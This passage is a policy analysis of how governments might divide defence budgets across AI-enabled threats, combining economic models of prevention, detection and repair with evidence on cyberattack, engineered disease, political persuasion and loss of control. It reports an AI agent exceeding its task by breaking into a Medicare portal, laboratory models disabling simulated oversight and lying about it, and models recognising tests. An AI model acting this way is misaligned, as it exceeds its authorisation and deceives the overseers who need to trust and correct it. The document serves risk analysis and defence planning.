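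Powell also considers threats that are partly strategic and partly natural, such as bioterrorism and new diseases. If a hospital system prepares for both, a terrorist group may switch to another kind of attack, but the protection against natural outbreaks remains. This is an argument for including natural risks when judging the return on biological defence.

The way a defender divides its budget can also give an attacker information. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007), the defender knows which sites are weak and must spend before the attacker chooses a target. Spending more on a weak site protects it but may reveal its weakness. A government that suddenly moves money into one domain may face the same problem.

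### Prevention, detection and repair

Within a domain, a government or company can try to stop attacks from succeeding, detect them, or repair the damage faster. Repair has no value when the damage is permanent, and detection may come too late.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study this choice for financial firms that use AI agents. Prevention in their model means removing an agent's ability to do something catastrophic, for example by withholding its permission to make certain payments. Detection catches harmful actions that people can still reverse. The defender divides a budget B between detection, D, and prevention, P, to minimise

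b e^(−D) + λ (1 + δD) e^(−2P)

The first term is the repairable harm, which starts at b and falls with detection. The second is the irreversible harm, which grows with the attacker's capability λ and falls with prevention. It also rises with detection at rate δ, because attackers who expect to be caught put more effort into harms that detection cannot stop.

The rule follows from moving the first small amount of money from prevention to detection. For each unit moved, repairable harm falls by b and irreversible harm rises by λ(2 + δ)e^(−2B). If the rise is at least as large as the fall, the whole budget should go to prevention. That happens when attacker capability reaches

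λ* = b e^(2B) / (2 + δ)

The paper's example sets b, B and δ to 1, which gives a threshold of about 2.46. At a capability of 1, the best plan still gives about a quarter of the budget to detection. At one and a half times the threshold, total harm is 1.50 if the defender spends the whole budget on prevention and 2.65 if the defender splits it equally.

Doubling the budget raises the capability threshold from 2.46 to about 18, because prevention has already removed most of the irreversible harm and further spending on it achieves little. The advice to spend nothing on detection above the threshold therefore applies to a defender whose budget stays fixed while attackers improve.

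Most of the result comes from assuming that detection can do nothing against irreversible harm. Even if detection diverted no attackers, the threshold would be only 3.7. The assumption fits a transfer that completes in a fraction of a second, but it fits less well when harm spreads over days or weeks, because early detection may then stop most of it from becoming permanent.

Nagaraj and Lee separately illustrate how spending on detection diverts an attacker's effort. The attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route that detection covers and one that it does not. As spending on detection rises from 0 to 4, the share of effort on the uncovered route rises from 14 per cent to almost 100 per cent, and the harm done through it rises from 0.15 to 0.40.

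Whether this makes detection harmful depends on the duration weight. With both kinds of harm weighted equally, detection reduces total harm in the example from 1.08 to 0.40, so it is well worth having. If harm through the uncovered route is permanent and counts 17 times as much, detection raises the total from about 3.5 to 6.9. Detection increases total harm once the weight is above about 3.7. This assumes the attacker always uses all of its effort. If better detection persuades some attackers to give up, the case for it is stronger.

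Better detection can also be a reason to spend more on prevention. In *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025), a defender first spends part of a budget on protecting computers from attack, then spends the rest on cleaning up those that attackers have compromised. Imperfect sensors indicate which computers need cleaning. As the sensors become more accurate, the best share of the budget to spend on prevention rises, because the defender wastes less clean-up money on healthy computers and so needs less of it.

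In Nagaraj and Lee's model, detection competes with prevention for money. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues take the quality of the sensors as given and use detection to guide repairs, and all the damage in their model is repairable. If no amount of clean-up could restore a computer, the defender should spend the whole budget on prevention, however good the sensors were.

Repair can even prevent attacks, by making them less profitable. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, describe a race to find a weakness in an AI system. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits itself first and the other responds. Here the defender first chooses a discovery rate, m, at which its own testers find weaknesses, and a repair rate, μ, at which it ends a successful attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker gives up if

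m × μ ≥ vr/c

where v is the attacker's gain per unit of time while the weakness stays usable, r is how productive its search is, and c is the cost of searching. The two rates multiply because the attacker's expected gain depends both on winning the race and on how long it can use what it finds. Doubling either rate therefore brings the defender equally close to deterrence.

Suppose the right-hand side is 4 and both rates start at 1. The attacker then wins the race half the time. If each unit of discovery costs 1.5, each unit of repair costs 2, and a compromise costs the defender 8 per unit of time, the options compare as follows.

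| Plan | Spending | Chance of compromise | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 0 | 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Best plan | 1.4 | 33% | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Cheapest deterrence | 3.4 | 0% | 0 | 3.4 |

Deterrence is possible in this example but costs more than it is worth. A defender should buy it only if discovery or repair is cheap enough.

Faster repair sometimes makes attacks shorter without making them rarer. In another of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, a defender who can invest only in discovery and one who can also invest in repair each have a 58 per cent chance of being compromised. The expected time under compromise is 0.58 for the first and 0.25 for the second, because the second has spent some of its budget on faster repair instead of discovery.

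That trade is unavailable when the damage is permanent. As the repair rate approaches zero, the discovery rate needed for deterrence rises without limit. Cutting the repair rate from 1 to 0.1, for example, raises the required discovery rate from 4 to 40. This part of the model assumes that the attacker gains for as long as the victim suffers, which fits spying or the theft of computing power. An attacker who destroys something may gain nothing from its staying destroyed, and so could be easier to deter than the formula implies.

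### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed budget. A government could instead assess each threat separately and fund every measure whose benefit exceeds its cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this rule gives the wrong answer when the threats are large enough to affect the whole economy.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption at that date. Averting one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both today and in the future. Relative risk aversion, η, is 2.

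If only one catastrophe threatened, people would give up at most 33 per cent of their consumption to avert it. If a second also threatened, they would give up as much as 40 per cent to avert either one, because people who may be very poor in the future gain more from anything that protects their consumption. Averting each catastrophe costs 35 per cent, so each measure now appears worthwhile. But people would give up only 60 per cent to avert both, not 80 per cent, because each sacrifice makes the next one more painful.

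After society has paid for the first measure, the second is worth only 33 per cent of remaining consumption, less than it costs. The best choice is to avert one catastrophe and accept the other, even though the two are identical. Averting both is still better than averting neither.

The general model has many kinds of catastrophe, each of which arrives at random and permanently reduces consumption. For each one, w is the largest share of consumption that people would give up for ever to eliminate it, and τ (tau) is the share they would actually have to give up. Martin and Pindyck convert both into changes in utility:

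B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

They summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply". Suppose society has already decided to avert catastrophe 1 and is considering catastrophe 2. Adding it raises the expression if 1 + B₁ + B₂ is greater than (1 + B₁)(1 + K₂), which simplifies to

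B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

Catastrophe 2 would need a ratio of only 1 if it were considered alone. The more valuable the first measure is, the higher the ratio the second must reach. The ordinary rule is correct when η is 1, and nearly correct when all the measures together are small.

Dealing with the worst catastrophe first can be a mistake. Suppose η is 2. Catastrophe X costs a third of consumption to avert, and people would pay up to half. Catastrophes Y and Z each cost a fifth, and people would pay up to three-eighths for each.

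| Catastrophes averted | Value of the expression |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Y only | 1.28 |
| X only | 1.33 |
| X and Y | 1.39 |
| X, Y and Z | 1.37 |
| Y and Z | 1.41 |

A government that starts by averting X, the best single choice, will add Y and then stop. It never reaches the best plan, which is to avert Y and Z but not X. With many threats, the only sure method is to compare all the combinations.

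Small threats can crowd out large ones in the same way, because money spent on averting each one raises the benefit that any other project must offer to be worth funding. If there are many small catastrophes, and averting each one costs 1.5 per cent of consumption and brings a benefit worth 2 per cent, society should avert about 17 of them when η is 2 but only 6 when η is 4.

Governments can seldom eliminate a threat completely, so Martin and Pindyck also allow partial measures. If the cost rises evenly as the risk falls, at most one catastrophe should get partial protection, and the rest should get either full protection or none. If each further reduction costs more than the last, as in the marginal rule, it is usually best to reduce many risks partway. Whether to concentrate or spread a budget therefore depends partly on how quickly returns diminish, which officials can study in past programmes.

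### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply their rule to seven threats, using figures they call rough. They include deaths in the fall in consumption by valuing a life at six times what a person consumes in a lifetime.

| Catastrophe | Average number per year | Average fall in consumption | Cost of averting it | Most people would pay, η = 2 | Avert? | Most people would pay, η = 4 | Avert? |
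|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

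All seven measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test at both levels of risk aversion (η = 2 and η = 4), but paying for all of them is never best. With η at 2, averting a climate catastrophe has a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.2. It fails because the five measures already chosen raise the required ratio to 1.45. Averting bioterrorism has a ratio of about 1.6 and passes. With η at 4, people care much more about the most severe outcomes, and averting a climate catastrophe passes while averting bioterrorism fails.

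The evidence behind these figures is uneven. The figures for floods, storms and earthquakes come from a study of 196 countries. The rate for nuclear terrorism is roughly the average of two opinions on the chance of an attack within ten years, about 50 per cent and about 5 per cent. Martin and Pindyck made a best guess at the cost of averting a pandemic because they knew of no estimates.

The assumption most relevant to AI is that a biological attack would be unlikely to kill large numbers of people. Suppose instead that an attack would be as severe as their mega-virus and as frequent as they assumed. In their equations, with η at 2, this raises the most that people would pay to avert it from 4.7 to 36 per cent of consumption. Averting it becomes the most valuable measure on the list, although the five catastrophes to avert remain the same. With η at 4, the expected loss is infinite and the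 rule gives no answer, a breakdown similar to the one Weitzman described.

In the model, every catastrophe lowers consumption permanently. To add a cyberattack with a two-year recovery, an analyst would first have to convert its damage into an equivalent permanent loss, about one-seventeenth as large at a discount rate of 3 per cent. Skipping that step would overstate the cyberattack's damage and, through the hurdle, could push a permanent threat off the list.

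The rule also assumes that the frequency and severity of each catastrophe are known and that the government chooses once, for all time. It therefore assigns no value to keeping a reserve or to being able to stop a measure if a threat proves minor. A government that expects to learn more about some threats could use the rule to choose what to fund now, keep some money back, and repeat the calculation for that money as its estimates improve.

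## What is known about repair in each AI-enabled threat domain

To divide a defence budget by the marginal rule, a government needs to know four things about each threat domain: how likely AI makes the harm, how much of the damage people can repair and how fast, how much the spending reduces the risk, and what it can still learn before committing the money. The earlier examples used invented numbers. Evidence exists for some of the four, but it is patchy.

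Most threat domains involve both reversible and irreversible losses. After a cyberattack on a hospital, engineers can restore the computers, but nobody can take back the patient records that the attackers copied or revive a patient who died during the outage. Health services can contain an outbreak of an engineered disease but cannot undo the deaths. An analyst should therefore give each loss its own duration weight and add up the results, instead of labelling the whole domain reversible or irreversible.

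### Cyberattack

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI is making cyberattacks faster and larger in scale, but that its effect on their frequency is unknown. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that attackers had used its models to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an intrusion. Ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock up data and demand payment) on industrial organisations rose by 87 per cent in a year. Bengio and colleagues think AI probably played a secondary part in the rise.

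As of February 2026, nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a whole attack by itself in the real world. That changed with a breach in Australia in June, which *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs from documents tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

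| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Repairs are under way | 87 |
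| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

The email came almost three months after the breach, and repairs were under way within four days of it. Better detection and reporting could therefore have shortened the exposure far more than faster repair. If OpenAI had told the agency as soon as it recorded the incident, the wait for a warning would have been about a third shorter.

The damage seems to have been small. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings and created a test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister as believing at that stage that the agent had not accessed any personal information.

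A similar breach of another system could have caused a permanent loss. Services Australia holds data on about 27.5 million Australians, according to the Australian National Audit Office. When a breach elsewhere exposes personal details, Services Australia matches records to find the people at risk of identity theft and adds security to their accounts. This can prevent later fraud but cannot make the details secret again.

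The best recent example of learning before committing comes from cryptography. HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving that a message or website is genuine), was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher who didn't specialize in that kind of cryptography worked with the company's Mythos Preview model to find a better attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000, after two years of expert review had missed the weakness.

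The attack cuts the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but restoring the intended security would require keys twice as large, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no working system had to change. According to PostQuantum.com, its designers withdrew it the next day.

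If replacing a flawed standard after deployment would cost $1 billion, a $100,000 search beforehand is worthwhile when it has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a flaw that people would otherwise discover too late. The type of standard also matters. Engineers can replace a broken signature scheme, but replacing a broken cipher does not protect old messages, because anyone who has stored copies can read them.

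Attackers can pay for the same kind of search, and defenders still have to check and act on what they find. In the same project, the model took a week to improve an attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was right. A 30-day review may therefore be long enough to find a serious flaw, but not always long enough to confirm and fix it. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an American executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary government review of that length before the release of the most capable models, and a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

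Most evidence on the benefits of spending on cyber defence comes from tests of tools. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The competition does not measure how much each extra billion spent reduces successful attacks, which a government needs to know when dividing a budget.

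Officials are nevertheless moving towards repair. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that Michael Duffy, the acting chief information security officer of the US government, urged organisations to focus on keeping their most important services running, because "things will go down". This advice makes sense for outages but does little for stolen data.

### Engineered disease

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one AI model did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments in a written test. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

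The best evidence on whether this knowledge helps people in the laboratory comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that model virus production, using a virus that does not cause disease.

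Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce this difference. On average, people with AI reached more of the intermediate steps in every task, and those who learned to grow cells did so about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

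That range is wide enough to matter for a budget. In the earlier example of dividing 20 billion, multiplying the chance of the permanent attack by 1.4 would move about 1.8 billion towards defence against it. The bottom of the range would move 1.5 billion away from that defence, and the top would move 4.8 billion towards it. These figures assume that the chance of an attack rises in proportion to novices' success, which nobody has shown.

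The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of people without AI to finish the core tasks and 40 per cent of those with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 280 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

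The result is limited in other ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. They were also novices at using AI, and two-fifths of those with access to it never uploaded an image for it to examine. Above all, the models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is reasonable evidence that those models did not turn most novices into capable virologists, but weak evidence about today's models or about trained biologists.

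Repair in this domain means stopping the spread of infection. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, by which time governments worldwide had recorded about 1.5 million deaths. None of those deaths could be reversed, but the total depended on how quickly people acted. If infections double every five days, starting the response ten days earlier means there are a quarter as many cases to deal with.

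Specialists disagree about how much prevention can achieve. One argument, published in Lawfare, is that prevention will fail against protein language models, AI systems that design new proteins, because even researchers often cannot tell whether a design is dangerous. On this view, the United States must respond faster than anyone can turn the technology into a weapon, and it needs the same models to design treatments. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more hopeful about prevention after the design stage in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

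These positions are compatible, since a government can pay for both screening and rapid response. But neither includes an estimate of how much risk a given sum would remove. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

A government can learn more before it commits its whole budget. Researchers could repeat the trial with current models and more people, and officials could test whether screening catches suspicious orders. Law and secrecy limit this work, because a realistic study of weapons development could break a treaty or spread dangerous knowledge. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, as Hong and colleagues did, and must judge how well the results apply to real weapons development.

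### Manipulation of politics

Researchers have measured AI's power to persuade more thoroughly than any other quantity here. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of almost 26,000 people in which AI-written text changed views on policy issues by 9 percentage points and human-written text changed them by 8. In another study, with almost 77,000 participants, conversations with AI moved opinions by about 12 points, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.8 points.

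Real campaigns have had less visible success. AI companies that investigated political influence attempts found little sign that people had shared the material widely, and only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media came from AI. Reaching an audience often costs more than writing the message, and voters also hear from the other side. These findings cover only detected material, so they could miss the most skilful campaigns.

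Some of the damage can be repaired. In a study of 2,190 people, a short conversation with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later. This is encouraging for correcting false beliefs, but it also suggests that a false belief planted in the same way might last as long.

Political decisions are harder to reverse than opinions. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence reports of a manipulation campaign on social media, and the country voted again the following May. Few courts will do this, and they need evidence soon after the vote. If nobody discovers the manipulation for years, voters can replace the government at the next election, but they cannot undo a war it started. Lost trust in elections and news may also persist, though nobody has a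 good estimate of how long.

Existing defences are weak. In one experiment, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the rate of correct identification only from 10.7 to 21.6 per cent. Further experiments would be cheap and quick, but learning whether a campaign changed an election is much harder because researchers cannot see how people would have voted without it.

### Loss of control over AI systems

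Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. No such event has happened, so experts have to judge its probability, and their views range from implausible to likely enough to need urgent attention. In laboratory tests that bear on this probability, models told to reach a goal at all costs have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In the Medicare breach, an agent also went beyond its task, but people kept control of it and could repair the damage.

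*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) first classifies incidents by whether they are reversible. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need plans to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. If it would be impossible, a response plan is useless and prevention is the only defence. Gruetzemacher proposes spending on security measures that could make regaining control extremely costly rather than impossible in some scenarios, such as physical switches that let people shut down power supplies even if a hostile system controls the software.

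This spending buys the ability to repair. At a 3 per cent discount rate, ending a yearly loss after ten years, rather than letting it continue forever, saves about 25 times the yearly loss, minus the cost of recovery. This calculation applies better to lost output or political freedom than to extinction, from which no recovery is possible.

Recovery could itself cause serious harm. The most drastic measures in Gruetzemacher's scheme include shutting down electricity networks, which would endanger people who depend on medical equipment and could disrupt food supplies. People would also have to eliminate the threat before restoring power, because a hostile system might have hidden dormant copies of itself.

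Preparing society for a shutdown would make officials more willing to order one when it is needed. If a needless shutdown does 1 unit of harm and failing to contain a real threat does 20, the earlier comparison of the two mistakes implies that officials should order a shutdown when they put the chance that the threat is real above about 5 per cent. If food reserves and backup power halve the harm from a shutdown, the threshold falls to about 2.4 per cent. Gruetzemacher considers automatic cut-offs for accidents, similar to the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls, politically easy enough to introduce now.

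Nobody knows how well any of these measures would work against a system more capable than its operators. Drills and tests on current models can reveal some weaknesses beforehand. But models increasingly detect when researchers are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

### Ranking defences by reversibility

Several organisations already use reversibility to set priorities. OpenAI made it an explicit criterion in 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which dangerous abilities the company tests for and guards against. The policy covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

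The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that the framework covers. Fortune (2025) reports that some experts welcomed the clearer categories while others criticised this removal. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical reason for it in the rules, that the effects of persuasion are neither instantaneous nor irremediable. He accepts that a company can give less attention to harms that people can deal with after they start, but he objects that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once it is working, and that a company needs to track dangers well before they become serious.

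Another weakness of the rule is that, as a condition for inclusion, it can exclude a slow, repairable harm that is likely and very large, even if spending on it would prevent more loss. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI avoids this by treating irreversibility more as a factor to weigh than as a requirement. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers following the code should consider whether damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse, alongside other factors such as how far and how quickly the harm could spread.

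Broad rankings of harm also hide differences within a category, so two losses of the same type can need different weights. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) ranks types of harm by irreversibility and treats most financial harm as recoverable through compensation, jobs or aid, but notes that people whom a system shuts out of financial services may suffer for much longer.

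Ranking single actions is more precise. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by whether someone could recover from them, and by default an agent needs permission for those that are harder to undo. Classifying an action still depends on its details, because deleting a public message doesn't make readers forget it, and restoring an old copy of a file may erase a colleague's later work. The paper tests severity separately, because an action may do serious harm even if its victims can later be compensated.

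Nagaraj and Lee define the expected harm from a single agent as the chance of a harmful action, multiplied by its severity and by how widely the harm spreads. They prove that when the harm is irreversible, neither reviewing actions nor undoing them can replace prevention. But earlier detection or better preparation can change how much harm becomes irreversible, as epidemics and Gruetzemacher's physical switches show.

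Kapoor and Narayanan object to one kind of prevention, restrictions on which AI models companies may release. They argue that competitors and freely downloadable models catch up within months, so restrictions cause only a short delay, and that governments should spend on resilience instead. Their argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, where a few months can be enough to repair many systems and most later damage is recoverable. It is less persuasive for engineered disease, because a single successful attack could kill many people before the response begins. Much of what they recommend against engineered disease, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, is itself prevention, so they disagree with supporters of restrictions mainly about who should bear the burden.

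### What funders spend

Bengio and colleagues list recent commitments to resilience, meaning society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded grants worth up to £4 million. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a $2 million fund, and Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to several causes, one of which is technical work on resilience. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

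These totals show who is paying but not how the money is divided among cyberattack, disease, manipulation and loss of control. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether moving a million from one domain to another would prevent more harm. Officials could start by publishing spending under the same headings as their risk assessments.

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments spend too little on resilience because it requires many agencies, legislatures and local bodies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. The benefits of resilience are also spread so widely that, as Bengio and colleagues point out, no single company or agency has enough reason to pay for it.

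### The four domains compared

In the table, "data" means measurements or documented cases, even if they cover only part of the question, and "judgement" means expert opinion or inference.

| Domain | How likely AI makes the harm | How much people can repair, and how fast | How much defence buys | What people can still learn before committing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | **Data:** AI has carried out real intrusions. **Judgement:** its share of the rise in attacks is probably secondary | **Data:** repairs to the Medicare portal were under way four days after the warning. **Judgement:** disclosed data stays disclosed | **Data:** one tool found 77% of planted flaws. **Judgement:** the fall in successful attacks per billion spent | **Data:** a $100,000 search found the HAWK weakness before deployment |
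| Engineered disease | **Data:** mid-2025 models multiplied novices' success by about 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62). **Judgement:** the effect of current models and the chance of an attack | **Data:** the first Covid-19 vaccine took 11 months. **Judgement:** how fast people could contain an engineered outbreak | **Judgement:** screening and rapid response both help, by an unknown amount | **Judgement:** larger trials and tests of screening would help, within legal limits |
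| Manipulation of politics | **Data:** AI persuades about as well as people in experiments. **Judgement:** its effect on real elections | **Data:** corrected beliefs stayed corrected for two months. **Judgement:** how long lost trust lasts | **Data:** labels raised detection of AI videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. **Judgement:** the effect on votes | **Data:** large experiments are practical. **Judgement:** whether their results apply to campaigns |
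| Loss of control | **Judgement:** experts range from implausible to urgent, with some laboratory evidence of relevant behaviour | **Judgement:** from extremely costly to impossible | **Judgement:** physical controls and reserves may make recovery possible | **Data:** tests reveal some dangerous behaviour. **Judgement:** how far to trust good behaviour in a test |
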